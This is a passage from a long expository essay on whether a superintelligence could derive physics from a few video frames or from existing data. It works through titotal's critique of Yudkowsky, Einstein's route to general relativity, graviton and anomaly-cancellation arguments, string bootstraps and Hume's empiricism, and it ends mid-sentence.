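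The starting weights also depend on the programming language, much as Tegmark's weights for mathematical structures depend on a choice of code. In an odd enough language, "ten zeros and then ones" is shorter than "zeros forever". Defenders reply that predictors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth's dilemma is that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because the computable approximations do not always come to agree.

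A superintelligence could still be much better at physics than people, who also manage without Solomonoff induction, but it would not have that method's guarantee. A reader of *That Alien Message* asked for a proof of concept that gave a computable approximation of the method three frames of a falling ball. Yudkowsky answered that any AI capable of this would be one that people had already made safe or one that was about to kill them. Researchers have since tested far weaker systems on simple physical data but have not run that experiment.

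### The apple in numbers

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. If someone lets go of the apple at the first frame, by the third it has fallen

$$\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.022 \text{ m}$$

or 2.2 cm. Suppose each pixel covers a millimetre. The apple drops about 5 pixels between the first two frames and about 16 between the next two. The difference, 11 pixels, measures the acceleration. If each position is uncertain by half a pixel, the 11 could be out by 2. So the frames give the acceleration to within about 20%, which amounts to a handful of bits out of 66 million. They cannot even show that the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration can be made to fit any three positions. That takes a fourth frame.

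Near the Earth's surface, the relative size of general relativity's corrections to Newton is about

$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} \approx 7\times 10^{-10}$$

where $M$ and $r$ are the Earth's mass and radius. Over a fall of 2.2 cm this comes to about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ m, which is smaller than an atom and about 65 million times smaller than a pixel. By using the apple's whole outline, a clever system might locate it a thousand times more precisely than one pixel. It would still be short by a factor of 65,000.

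A perfect camera would not help much either. Both theories predict an almost constant acceleration, and its size depends on the mass and radius of the Earth, which the observer does not know. The predicted accelerations differ by less than one part in a billion, and a slightly heavier planet would produce the same difference. The observer could not infer even Newton's inverse-square law. Gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, but in 1/15 of a second this moves the apple only about $2.5\times10^{-11}$ m farther than a constant pull would.

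The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories where they were. If Newton's theory has a shortest program of $K_N$ bits and relativity one of $K_R$ bits, then

$$\frac{P(\text{relativity}\mid\text{frames})}{P(\text{Newton}\mid\text{frames})} \approx 2^{K_N-K_R}$$

Only prior simplicity can favour relativity here. If Newton's program is 100 bits shorter than relativity's, the odds against relativity are about $10^{30}$ to 1. If relativity's program is 10 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are about a thousand to 1.

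The claim also depends on what it means to have relativity "as a hypothesis". Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives, so in that sense the apple is unnecessary. The claim is interesting only if relativity ranks high among those hypotheses.

### titotal's critique

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a detailed critique in 2023. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of an apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give relativity a fairly high probability. The second of these is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal acknowledges that there are other readings.

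titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly as it falls, marks near its middle shift farther than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame introduces acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Nor does a larger file necessarily hold more useful information: a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly better than one from a toy camera.

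The video does not show that masses attract each other. Two apples side by side fall straight down, without visibly moving toward each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Alone in empty space, the apples would take a little over a day to meet; titotal says five days because of an arithmetic slip. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed a delicate balance, lead balls of about 160 kg and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

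Several other hypotheses fit the frames just as well:

- The camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up.
- The ground pulls on everything with a constant force.
- Some unseen property, like electric charge, draws objects to the ground.
- Objects simply accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal thinks that Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. That is probably overstated, because in Solomonoff induction a large number adds little complexity if it has a short description, as $10^{25}$ does. A commenter also pointed out that any sensible observer would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture. But a constant pull is simpler still and fits equally well, so titotal's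 main point holds. The spaceship explanation helps titotal less, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed room could not distinguish gravity from acceleration. A mind that took the spaceship seriously would already have one of relativity's main ideas, though not its equations.

The blade of grass helps even less. How far it bends depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, so a stiff blade in strong gravity can look exactly the same in the picture as a floppy one in weak gravity.

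Some commenters thought light was a more promising route than gravity. The spectrum of sunlight has dark lines at particular wavelengths, which were important clues to quantum mechanics, and its overall shape is close to that of an ideal hot body. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, the total light through a red, a green and a blue filter. Each filter lets through a band roughly 100 nanometres wide, while the dark lines are mostly much less than one nanometre wide. A lens spreads colours slightly, as a prism does, but lens makers work to suppress the effect. titotal is clearly right about ordinary webcam footage, though a camera with a spectrograph attached could record the lines.

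titotal then reveals that neither picture in the critique is real. The apple comes from a computer-generated video and the grass from a 3D modelling project, and neither program includes Newton's gravity or Einstein's. An observer who derived relativity from them would be wrong about what had produced the images. titotal adds that anyone simulating an apple would use the simplest rules that worked, so an observer who might be in a simulation has even less reason to believe in relativity.

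The fake pictures show that a program without our laws of physics can produce a convincing apple, but inferring our laws from such a picture could still be reasonable. Commenters replied that somebody made the model, probably after seeing real apples, and that a program that draws an apple in detail may be longer than the basic laws of physics. An observer could be wrong about how the video was made but right about the world in which someone made it. The weight each possibility deserves depends on the prior, which neither side calculated.

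### Is relativity the simpler theory?

One commenter made the stronger reply that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same force near the Earth, so seeing that force is no evidence for Newton over Einstein. People treat Newton's theory as the default because they learn it first and find it easier. Relativity might be at least as simple to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with flat geometry.

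titotal answered that Einstein's equations take more symbols once someone writes them out in full, and that a programmer who wanted to simulate an apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward pull. The commenter replied that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Newton's theory is certainly quicker to run, but Solomonoff induction ignores running time and counts only the length of the program.

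The commenter is right about running time. But a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to be a program that outputs predictions, so it needs a compact equation plus instructions for solving it and turning the result into pixels. This part of the dispute remains open, because nobody in the exchange worked out the length of either program, and no general method can find the shortest one. The ranking might also change with the programming language. The length of the shortest program can differ between two languages by up to the length of a translator between them, which could easily exceed the difference in length between the programs for Newton's and Einstein's theories.

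The two sides moved closer to agreement. titotal conceded that relativity could be called the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames, but suggested that a mind that already had quantum field theory would find relativity natural, because a quantum theory with a massless spin-2 particle leads to it. That may be true, but the mind would first need a reason to believe in quantum field theory, and seeing the apple would not give it one.

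Another group of replies compared the number of bits in the theory with the number in the video. One commenter guessed that relativity or quantum field theory would fit in under a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. Another answered that most of a successful hypothesis would consist of "bridge rules" connecting the laws to the pixels, such as that there is a camera, that it is on a planet, and that the planet has apples. An ideal predictor might prefer more complicated laws if they made the bridge rules shorter. This is a good objection, but a simpler one is that nearly all the megabytes describe the apple's skin, the background and the noise in the sensor. The apple's motion supplies only a few bits about gravity, and Yudkowsky's own third limit rules out counting the uncorrelated bits.

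The last reply was an anthropic argument, based on the fact that observers exist. Most possible laws would produce nobody to build a camera. In purely classical physics, electrons would spiral into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second, so there would be no chemistry and no real apples. titotal answered that a simulated apple needs no chemistry, but this answer is incomplete because somebody still had to build the computer. The argument is much more informative about quantum mechanics than about gravity, since as far as anyone knows a planet could orbit its star and support life under Newton's law. To use the argument fully, a mind would also have to calculate which laws produce living things, which is far beyond what people can do today.

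### A few minutes of video

The bolder claim is that a superintelligence could derive Newton's physics, relativity and probably quantum mechanics from a few minutes of ordinary video. One defender argued that every picture of the night sky shows gravity bending light, and that astronomers before Einstein saw this but ignored it because they couldn't explain it.

Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight by the Sun's gravity in 1919, and they looked for it because Einstein had predicted it. Light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree, but stars that close to the Sun are visible only during an eclipse. When the sky is fully dark, with the Sun at least 18 degrees below the horizon, the bending shifts the apparent position of any visible star by at most about 0.03 arcseconds, while one pixel of a phone camera covers about 60 arcseconds.

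The sky is still a much better place than an orchard to look for the law of gravity. Newton tested his law by comparing an apple with the Moon, which is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre and accelerates about 1/3,600 as much, as an inverse-square law requires. An observer needs to know the Moon's distance to make that comparison. The planets are useful too, but Mars typically moves only about a tenth of a pixel against the stars in five minutes.

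Kepler worked from about twenty years of observations by Tycho Brahe, accurate to roughly an arcminute, which is about one pixel of a phone camera. A phone that filmed the planets for twenty years would therefore record data about as good as Kepler's, and a superintelligence could surely derive Newton's laws from it. Relativity would be harder to derive, because Mercury's orbit drifts only about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict. That comes to less than 9 arcseconds in twenty years, or under a sixth of a pixel. A superintelligence might detect even that by averaging many thousands of frames, but it would then be relying on a long astronomical record.

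## The view that consistency and existing data may be enough

A superintelligence might be able to derive fundamental physics if it had everything that people have already measured. The main argument for this claim is that quantum mechanics and special relativity are very hard to combine. If few theories combine them, a handful of known facts might be enough to pick the right one. The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed says in Live Science's *Why a Physics Revolution Might Be on Its Way* that it is "almost impossible to monkey around with the rules and not be wrong immediately".

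Eugene Wigner gave an early example in 1939. He worked out what kinds of particle can exist if quantum mechanics and special relativity both hold, and found that he could classify nearly all of them by mass and spin. Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, and it comes only in multiples of one half, such as 1/2 for the electron and 1 for the photon, the particle of light. So a theorist who wants to explain a force can choose from a short list of particles that might carry it.

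### Einstein's eight years

Einstein's route to general relativity is the best historical case for this view, because he needed hardly any new measurements between 1907 and 1915. In 1907 he realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel their own weight, because all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Loránd Eötvös had tested whether different materials fall equally to about one part in 20 million by 1889. Einstein's other starting point was special relativity, which conflicts with Newton's theory because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance.

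In 1911 Einstein used these two facts to predict that light grazing the Sun bends by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure. He needed a full theory to account for the rest of the bending, which comes from the curvature of space.

He began looking for one in 1912 with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and his notes from that winter survive as the Zurich notebook. According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023), he wrote a field equation in its last pages, discarded it, and later described it as fundamentally correct. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory, now called the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, whose equations held only in certain coordinate systems. *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* notes that Einstein published equations from the notebook period as the final ones in November 1915.

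At least three mistakes kept him on the wrong path:

- He expected space to stay flat around a weak, unchanging source of gravity. In the correct theory it curves slightly.
- He devised the "hole argument". Take a region with no matter in it and relabel the points inside, leaving everything outside alone. If the equations hold in all coordinates, the relabelled field is a solution too, so the matter outside seems not to determine the field inside. Einstein concluded that no such equations could be right. But the two solutions describe the same situation, just as two maps with different grids can describe the same city.
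- He made an arithmetic error when he checked whether the *Entwurf* equations held in a rotating frame. They don't. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) raises the possibility that he found the slip only when he redid the calculation in 1915.

*From the Berlin "ENTWURF" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012) draws on letters in which Einstein explained why he gave up the theory. One reason was its failure in rotating frames, and another was that it predicted only 18 of the about 45 arcseconds per century of drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain.

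Seen from the Earth, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century, and the wobble of the Earth's axis and the pull of the other planets account for all but the modern figure of 43. In general relativity, the extra drift per orbit is

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ is half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43.0 arcseconds, and nothing in the formula can be adjusted to improve the fit. Einstein got this answer within days of settling on new equations. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) traces his speed to earlier work: he and his friend Michele Besso had already done the same calculation for the *Entwurf*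 theory.

This history is good evidence for the claim that existing data may be enough, but poor evidence for any stronger claim. Einstein's errors were errors of reasoning, and a more careful mind could probably have finished the theory in 1913 with the same facts. That year the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström also had a consistent theory, which was simpler than Einstein's. It described gravity by one number at each point of spacetime, agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall alike. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would drift backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century, so an anomaly that astronomers had known about since 1859 was enough to rule it out.

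### Gravity as a massless particle

Starting in the 1950s, physicists found another way to derive Einstein's equations, using particles instead of geometry. They assumed that a particle, the graviton, carries gravity as the photon carries electromagnetism. *Lectures on gravitation* (2017) considers the possible spins. A spin-0 graviton would couple to a quantity that is zero for light, so gravity would not bend light. Nordström's theory is of this type. A spin-1 graviton would make masses repel each other, as like charges do. Spin 2 is the next simplest choice. The graviton should also be massless, because a massive one would make gravity weaken much faster than an inverse-square law over long distances.

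Weinberg (1964), in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, showed how much follows from these properties. He considered a collision that also gives off a graviton of very low energy. Such a graviton almost always comes from one of the particles entering or leaving the collision, and each particle contributes in proportion to some strength $G_i$ with which it couples to gravity. *D-branes and Non-Perturbative Quantum Field Theory* (2012) sets out the steps. Observers moving at different speeds will agree about the result only if

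$$\sum_{\text{in}} G_i\,p_i = \sum_{\text{out}} G_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ stands for a particle's energy and momentum together. Energy and momentum are also conserved, so the same equation holds without the $G_i$. Now let particles A and B bounce off each other, with A's momentum changing from $p_A$ to $p_A'$. Multiplying the conservation law by $G_B$ and subtracting it from the first equation leaves

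$$(G_A - G_B)(p_A - p_A') = 0$$

The collision did change A's momentum, so $G_A = G_B$. Every particle must therefore couple to gravity with the same strength per unit of energy, which means that all bodies fall alike. Weinberg could thus derive a fact that Einstein had taken from experiment.

For a massless particle of spin 1, the same reasoning gives conservation of electric charge. For spin 3 or more, it gives conditions that ordinary collisions violate unless the coupling is zero, so no such particle can carry a long-range force. In a second paper, published in 1965, Weinberg derived Maxwell's and Einstein's field equations.

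Stanley Deser gave a shorter derivation of general relativity in 1970 and restated it in *Gravity from self-interaction redux* (Deser 2009). A gravitational field carries energy, so if gravity couples to all energy, the field must act as a source for itself. This adds more energy, which must also act as a source, and so on. Deser found variables in which this otherwise endless series stops after one step, and the sum is general relativity.

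Some physicists dispute how much Deser's derivation proves. In *From Gravitons to Gravity*, Thanu Padmanabhan argues that the usual method needs extra assumptions to lead uniquely to Einstein's theory, in part because the energy of a gravitational field has no unique definition. Deser replied that such critics take too narrow a view of self-coupling. Weinberg derived the equal coupling of all particles to gravity without this method, so the dispute matters less than it seems to.

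The result holds only at low energies. *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier* (2010) explains that Einstein's theory is essentially the only option if the equations contain no more than two derivatives. Terms with more derivatives are also consistent, but their coefficients are unknown, and they become important near the Planck scale. So the argument singles out general relativity where physicists have already tested it and leaves quantum gravity open. Even the assumption that the graviton has no mass rests on observation. *Universally Coupled Massive Gravity, III* (2015) describes families of theories in which the graviton has a mass, and gravitational-wave detectors can show only that any mass is below about $10^{-23}$ electronvolts.

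### Dirac's equation

In 1928 Paul Dirac tried to make the quantum theory of the electron fit special relativity, in which energy and momentum obey

$$E^2 = p^2c^2 + m^2c^4$$

Dirac wanted an equation for $E$ itself, because the obvious quantum equation based on $E^2$ seemed to give negative probabilities. So he wrote

$$E = c(\alpha_1p_1 + \alpha_2p_2 + \alpha_3p_3) + \beta mc^2$$

and asked what the alphas and beta would have to be for the square of this to give back the original. Each must square to 1, and the cross terms must cancel, so that for example $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \alpha_2\alpha_1 = 0$. No ordinary numbers can do this. Tables of numbers with at least four rows and columns can, and the electron's wave must then have four components instead of one.

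Two of the components describe the electron's two directions of spin, which physicists had inferred from atomic spectra in 1925. Dirac's equation also gave the strength of the electron's magnetism to within about 0.1%. But the other two components had negative energy. Dirac suggested that electrons normally fill all the negative-energy states, and that an empty one would look like a positively charged particle. In 1930 he proposed that these holes were protons, the only positive particles known at the time.

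Other physicists soon found that this could not be right. Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and Robert Oppenheimer calculated that if holes were protons, ordinary atoms would destroy themselves in a fraction of a second. In 1931 Dirac accepted that the hole had to be a new particle, the anti-electron. Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays in 1932, though he had not set out to test Dirac's idea.

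Dirac's prediction of antimatter is perhaps the most impressive ever to come from consistency. It does not depend on the details of his equation, since Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed in 1934 that charged particles of spin 0 need antiparticles too. But consistency did not determine which particles the equation applied to. For the proton, it predicts a magnetic moment of 1 nuclear magneton. Otto Stern's group measured about 2.5 in 1933, and the modern value is 2.79. The prediction fails because the proton is made of quarks.

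### Quantum theory from simple axioms

The arguments about gravitons and electrons assume quantum mechanics. In 2001 Lucien Hardy's *Quantum Theory From Five Reasonable Axioms* tried to derive its mathematical framework as well. Hardy used two numbers to describe a system. $N$ is the number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty, and $K$ is the number of probabilities needed to specify the system's state completely. In classical probability $K = N$, and in quantum theory $K = N^2$. A coin and an electron's spin both have $N = 2$, but $K$ is 2 for the coin and 4 for the spin.

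In rough terms, Hardy's axioms are:

- Repeated trials give stable frequencies.
- A system confined to $M$ distinguishable states behaves like any other system with $N = M$.
- When two systems are combined, their values of $N$ multiply, and so do their values of $K$.
- Between any two pure states, meaning states of maximal knowledge, there is a continuous and reversible transformation.
- $K$ is as small as the other axioms allow.

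Hardy showed from the axioms about confined and combined systems that $K = N^r$ for some whole number $r$. Classical theory has $r = 1$ and quantum theory has $r = 2$. The axiom about combined systems also explains why quantum mechanics uses complex numbers. With only real numbers, $K = N(N+1)/2$, which is 3 for one two-state system and 10 for a pair, but the axiom requires $3 \times 3 = 9$ for the pair.

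Continuity separates the quantum case from the classical one. A coin can go from heads to tails only by a jump, while an electron's spin can turn smoothly from up to down through other pure states. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* notes that deleting the word "continuous" from Hardy's axioms gives classical probability instead of quantum theory. *On the notion of reconstruction of quantum theory* finds continuity assumptions in various other axiom systems too, and attributes the quantum outcome largely to them. *Introduction to the book "Quantum Theory* (2018) describes Hardy's axiom that $K$ should be small as less well motivated than the others, and adds that he later found axioms that only classical and quantum theory satisfy.

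Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti separated quantum theory from classical theory differently in *Informational derivation of Quantum Theory* (2010). They started with five axioms that classical theory also satisfies and added purification, which says that any system whose state is only partly known could be part of a larger system whose state is fully known. This is impossible for coins, because anyone who knows everything about two coins knows which way up each one is. But physicists can prepare two electrons in an exactly known joint state, even though the spin of each electron, measured alone, is completely random.

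The reconstructions show that quantum theory is much less arbitrary than its textbook rules suggest. But classical theory is also consistent, and people learned from experiments on atoms and light that they needed to replace it. Everyone who worked on the reconstructions already knew which theory they were trying to reach. The axioms also apply equally to an electron's spin and to any other two-state system, so they don't specify which particles or forces exist.

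### The charges of one generation

The Standard Model's matter particles come in three generations, which have the same charges but different masses. The lightest contains the up and down quarks, the electron and a neutrino. Each particle has a hypercharge $Y$, which is closely related to its electric charge:

$$Q = T + Y$$

Here $T$ is $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ for the two particles in a pair that the weak force can turn into each other, and zero for unpaired particles.

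An anomaly occurs when quantum effects break a conservation law that holds in the classical version of a theory. If the broken law concerns the charge behind a force, the theory is inconsistent, so the contributions of all the particles to the anomaly must cancel. The table covers one generation of particles and, as is standard, replaces each right-handed particle with its left-handed antiparticle. Each quark counts three times because it comes in three "colours", the charges of the strong force.

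| Left-handed particles | $Y$ | States | States × $Y$ | States × $Y^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down quarks | 1/6 | 6 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Anti-up quark | −2/3 | 3 | −2 | −32/36 |
| Anti-down quark | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 4/36 |
| Neutrino and electron | −1/2 | 2 | −1 | −9/36 |
| Positron (anti-electron) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36/36 |
| Total | | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Both sums must be zero, and they are. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) lists two more conditions, which involve the weak and strong forces, and points out that physicists built most of the model before they knew about any of these conditions.

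One can also run the argument backwards. Let $q$ be the unknown hypercharge of the up and down quarks. The condition from the weak force gives the neutrino and electron $-3q$. The condition from the strong force makes the anti-up and anti-down add up to $-2q$. The plain sum then gives the positron $6q$, and the sum of cubes leaves a quadratic equation for the anti-up and anti-down:

$$x^2 + 2qx - 8q^2 = 0$$

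Its roots are $-4q$ and $2q$. So $q$ alone determines all five hypercharges, apart from an unusual solution with $q = 0$, and setting $q = 1/6$ reproduces the table.

This explains why atoms are neutral. A proton contains two up quarks and one down, so its charge is $2(\tfrac12+q) + (-\tfrac12+q) = \tfrac12+3q$. The electron's charge is $-\tfrac12-3q$. The two cancel whatever $q$ is, and experiments have found that they match in size to about one part in $10^{21}$. The value of $q$ follows from one further fact, that the electric force treats left-handed and right-handed particles alike. The left-handed up quark has charge $\tfrac12+q$ and the right-handed one has charge $4q$, and these are equal only if $q = 1/6$.

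There is even a connection to number theory. The plain sum is a condition that comes from gravity, and *Hypercharge Quantisation and Fermat's Last Theorem* (2019) concerns what happens without it. If the anti-up and anti-down have hypercharges $-q-s$ and $-q+s$, and the positron has $y$, then the sum of cubes becomes

$$y^3 = (3q+s)^3 + (3q-s)^3$$

Fermat's Last Theorem states that two nonzero whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and the same holds for fractions. So if all the hypercharges are fractions, one of these three terms must be zero, which leads back to the same solutions.

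Anomalies have also helped physicists predict particles. Experimenters discovered the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, in 1975 and the bottom quark two years later. The introduction *Standard Model* explains that anomalies cancel only if the particles come in complete sets. So the tau and the bottom quark needed partners, and experimenters found the top quark in 1995 and the tau neutrino in 2000.

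But the argument starts from the known forces and most of the known particles. Given the forces and a few other assumptions, *Understanding the Standard Model* derives 15 as the smallest number of particle states that avoids anomalies, which matches the table. According to *A Note on Charge Quantization Through Anomaly Cancellation*, the conclusion about charges is also limited: with one generation, it holds only if there is no right-handed neutrino, and with several generations, the charges can become adjustable again. Since neutrinos have mass, right-handed ones may well exist. The charges would be fixed again if neutrinos were their own antiparticles, but experiments have not yet settled whether they are.

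### String theory from general conditions

For quantum gravity, the nearest thing to these arguments is the bootstrap, in which physicists list conditions that any theory should meet and then look for everything that meets them. They usually work with scattering amplitudes, the functions that give the probabilities of different outcomes when particles collide. The simplest one in string theory is the Veneziano amplitude of 1968:

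$$A(s,t) = \frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}$$

Here $s$ is the square of the collision energy, $t$ measures how much momentum the particles exchange, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The function becomes infinite when $s$ is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these values corresponds to particles the collision can create, like the successive notes of a vibrating string. The Veneziano amplitude describes the scattering of strings with loose ends, while the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude describes the scattering of closed loops, including gravitons.

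In *A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings*, Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024) derived the Veneziano amplitude by assuming that the chance of scattering falls faster than any power of the energy, and that all but finitely many of the exchanged particles cancel out at an infinite series of values of $t$. When they required only that the amplitude vanish at high energy, they got a family of solutions with three free parameters. For gravitons, *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2024) found a family with two free parameters.

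In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) derived both amplitudes from a new pair of assumptions. They kept the rapid fall at high energy, which they call ultrasoftness. They also proved that any consistent amplitude must have certain zeros, which are values of $t$ where particular contributions vanish. Their second assumption is that the amplitude has no other zeros. They describe it as their least conservative assumption, since extra zeros would not make an amplitude inconsistent. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) reports a harsher objection from the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, who calls deriving strings from ultrasoftness "sophistry" because ultrasoftness was already a known property of strings.

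That criticism applies much less to Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*. They started from an ordinary theory of particles without gravity and gave it the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, a symmetry that relates particles of different spin. Unknown physics at short distances shows up in such a theory as a series of small corrections, whose sizes are normally free. By requiring collisions with up to six particles to be consistent, and adding a condition about mirror reflection, they found that the corrections are related. One of the relations is

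$$a_{2,0} = \frac{2}{5}\,\frac{a_{0,0}^2}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the strength of the force. In string theory, with suitable units, $a_{0,0} = g^2\pi^2/6$ and $a_{2,0} = g^2\pi^4/90$, which satisfy it exactly. When they added the requirement that probabilities be positive, the numerical solutions closed in on the Veneziano amplitude. The mirror condition does essential work, however. Elvang and colleagues mention a known theory with the same supersymmetry that violates the condition and does not contain these strings.

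*Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) proved the relations to every order and extended them to gravity. The gravitational case must also assume that the lightest massive particles have only finitely many different spins, because otherwise an alternative with infinitely many spins at a single mass also fits. *Cornering the Heterotic String* (Chiang, Huang and Weng, 2026) combined gravity with another force and narrowed the possibilities to a thin band next to the heterotic string, one version of string theory. In the family of forces it studied, labelled by a whole number $N$, the band disappears from the numerical results at $N = 49$. So consistency with gravity may limit which forces can exist.

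With fewer assumptions, consistency no longer singles out string theory. In *Where is tree-level heterotic string theory?*, Boisvert, Knop and Rastelli (2026) assumed half as much supersymmetry and otherwise only general principles about collisions between two particles. The heterotic string satisfied all their conditions, but it lay in the interior of the allowed region, where nothing distinguished it from its neighbours.

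All these results also use the "tree-level" approximation, which leaves out processes in which extra particles briefly appear and vanish. And experiments have found no sign of supersymmetry. In Wolchover's article, the physicist Pedro Vieira guesses that a similar uniqueness holds for the particles of the real world, but expects a proof to be difficult or impossible.

A deeper objection is to the bootstrap's starting point, collisions in flat spacetime. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, told Wolchover that spacetime near the Planck scale may be so far from flat that such collisions mean nothing there. Grant Remmen, one of the bootstrappers, answered that any full theory should still predict what happens when particles collide in flat space. He is probably right, but the prediction need not have the properties that the bootstrap assumes. Arkani-Hamed himself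 concludes in *The Future of Fundamental Physics* (2012) that spacetime is only an approximate notion. If so, the principles that restrict theories so tightly may be approximate as well.

### What experiment supplied

Each of these results needed something from outside, though sometimes surprisingly little.

| Result | What came from experiment | What stayed free |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's general relativity | Equal fall, the speed of light, Newton's law for weak gravity, Mercury's orbit | $G$ and the cosmological constant |
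| General relativity from gravitons | Quantum mechanics, relativity, and a long-range attraction that also acts on light | The same, plus everything near the Planck scale |
| Dirac's equation | Quantum mechanics, relativity and the existence of the electron | The electron's mass and charge |
| Quantum theory from axioms | The failure of classical physics for atoms and light | All particles and forces, and the size of Planck's constant |
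| Hypercharges | The three forces and most of the particles | The number of generations and all the masses |
| String amplitudes | Quantum mechanics and relativity, but no evidence for supersymmetry | The size of the strings and how strongly they interact |

No consistency argument has yet explained why our world has the forces it does. A universe with only electrons, light and gravity, for example, would have no anomalies, because the electron's left-handed and right-handed versions carry the same charge. Consistency can be far more restrictive in ten dimensions with supersymmetry. Boisvert and colleagues recall that freedom from anomalies then leaves only two possible groups of forces, SO(32) and $E_8\times E_8$, both much larger than the Standard Model's. To get from ten dimensions to four, a theorist has to curl up the other six, and the many ways of doing so make up the string landscape.

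The number of generations is also free, since the anomalies cancel within each generation, as *Lectures on Field Theory and the Standard Model* (2023) points out. But existing data provided a clue. In 1964, experimenters had found that the weak force treats matter and antimatter slightly differently. In 1973, Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa showed that a model with three generations could produce this difference, while one with two could not unless something extra was added. Their three-generation proposal needed six quarks, when physicists knew of only three. It was one of several options in their paper, and only later discoveries showed that it was right. By 2006, measurements at CERN had put the number of light neutrino types at $2.984 \pm 0.008$.

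As for the constants, someone could double the electron's mass in the Standard Model without making the theory inconsistent.

The claim that existing data may be enough looks strongest for the form of a law, once people know roughly which particles and forces it has to cover. Nobody knows this for quantum gravity near the Planck scale. A defender can still hope that the necessary clue is already on record, as the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was for 56 years before general relativity accounted for it.

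## The view that experiment cannot be replaced

Empiricists hold that even a superintelligence could learn the laws of nature only by observing nature. Part of their case is philosophical and applies to every law. Physics also gives them a specific reason to doubt that existing observations contain the clue to quantum gravity.

### Hume's perfect reasoner

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that the opposite of any matter of fact is possible, because it never implies a contradiction. However sure we are that the sun will rise tomorrow, the idea that it won't is not contradictory in the way a four-sided triangle is. The same is true of physical laws. Someone who has never seen one billiard ball hit another cannot deduce what will happen, since it is as easy to imagine both balls stopping dead as the second one rolling away.

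Hume applied this to an ideal mind too. He imagined Adam, newly created with perfect powers of reasoning, and held that Adam could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. A physiologist today can work that out, but only by using laws of chemistry and physics that people learned from experiments. Adam would have to derive those laws by logic alone, and he couldn't, because other laws, such as the rules of the Game of Life, are also logically consistent.

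Hume's argument also limits what experiments can do. Every law covers cases that nobody has observed, and no number of past sunrises logically guarantees another. A mind that learns from data therefore needs some preference among hypotheses before the data arrive, such as the preference for short programs in Solomonoff induction. An empiricist can accept this, because empiricists claim only that reasoning cannot establish the laws of physics without observation.

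### Rival theories that fit the same data

Even with observations, underdetermination remains a problem, as nineteenth-century astronomers discovered with Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the place he gave. When he identified the drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, he proposed another unseen planet, which people named Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law instead. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2, each orbit of Mercury drifts by an extra

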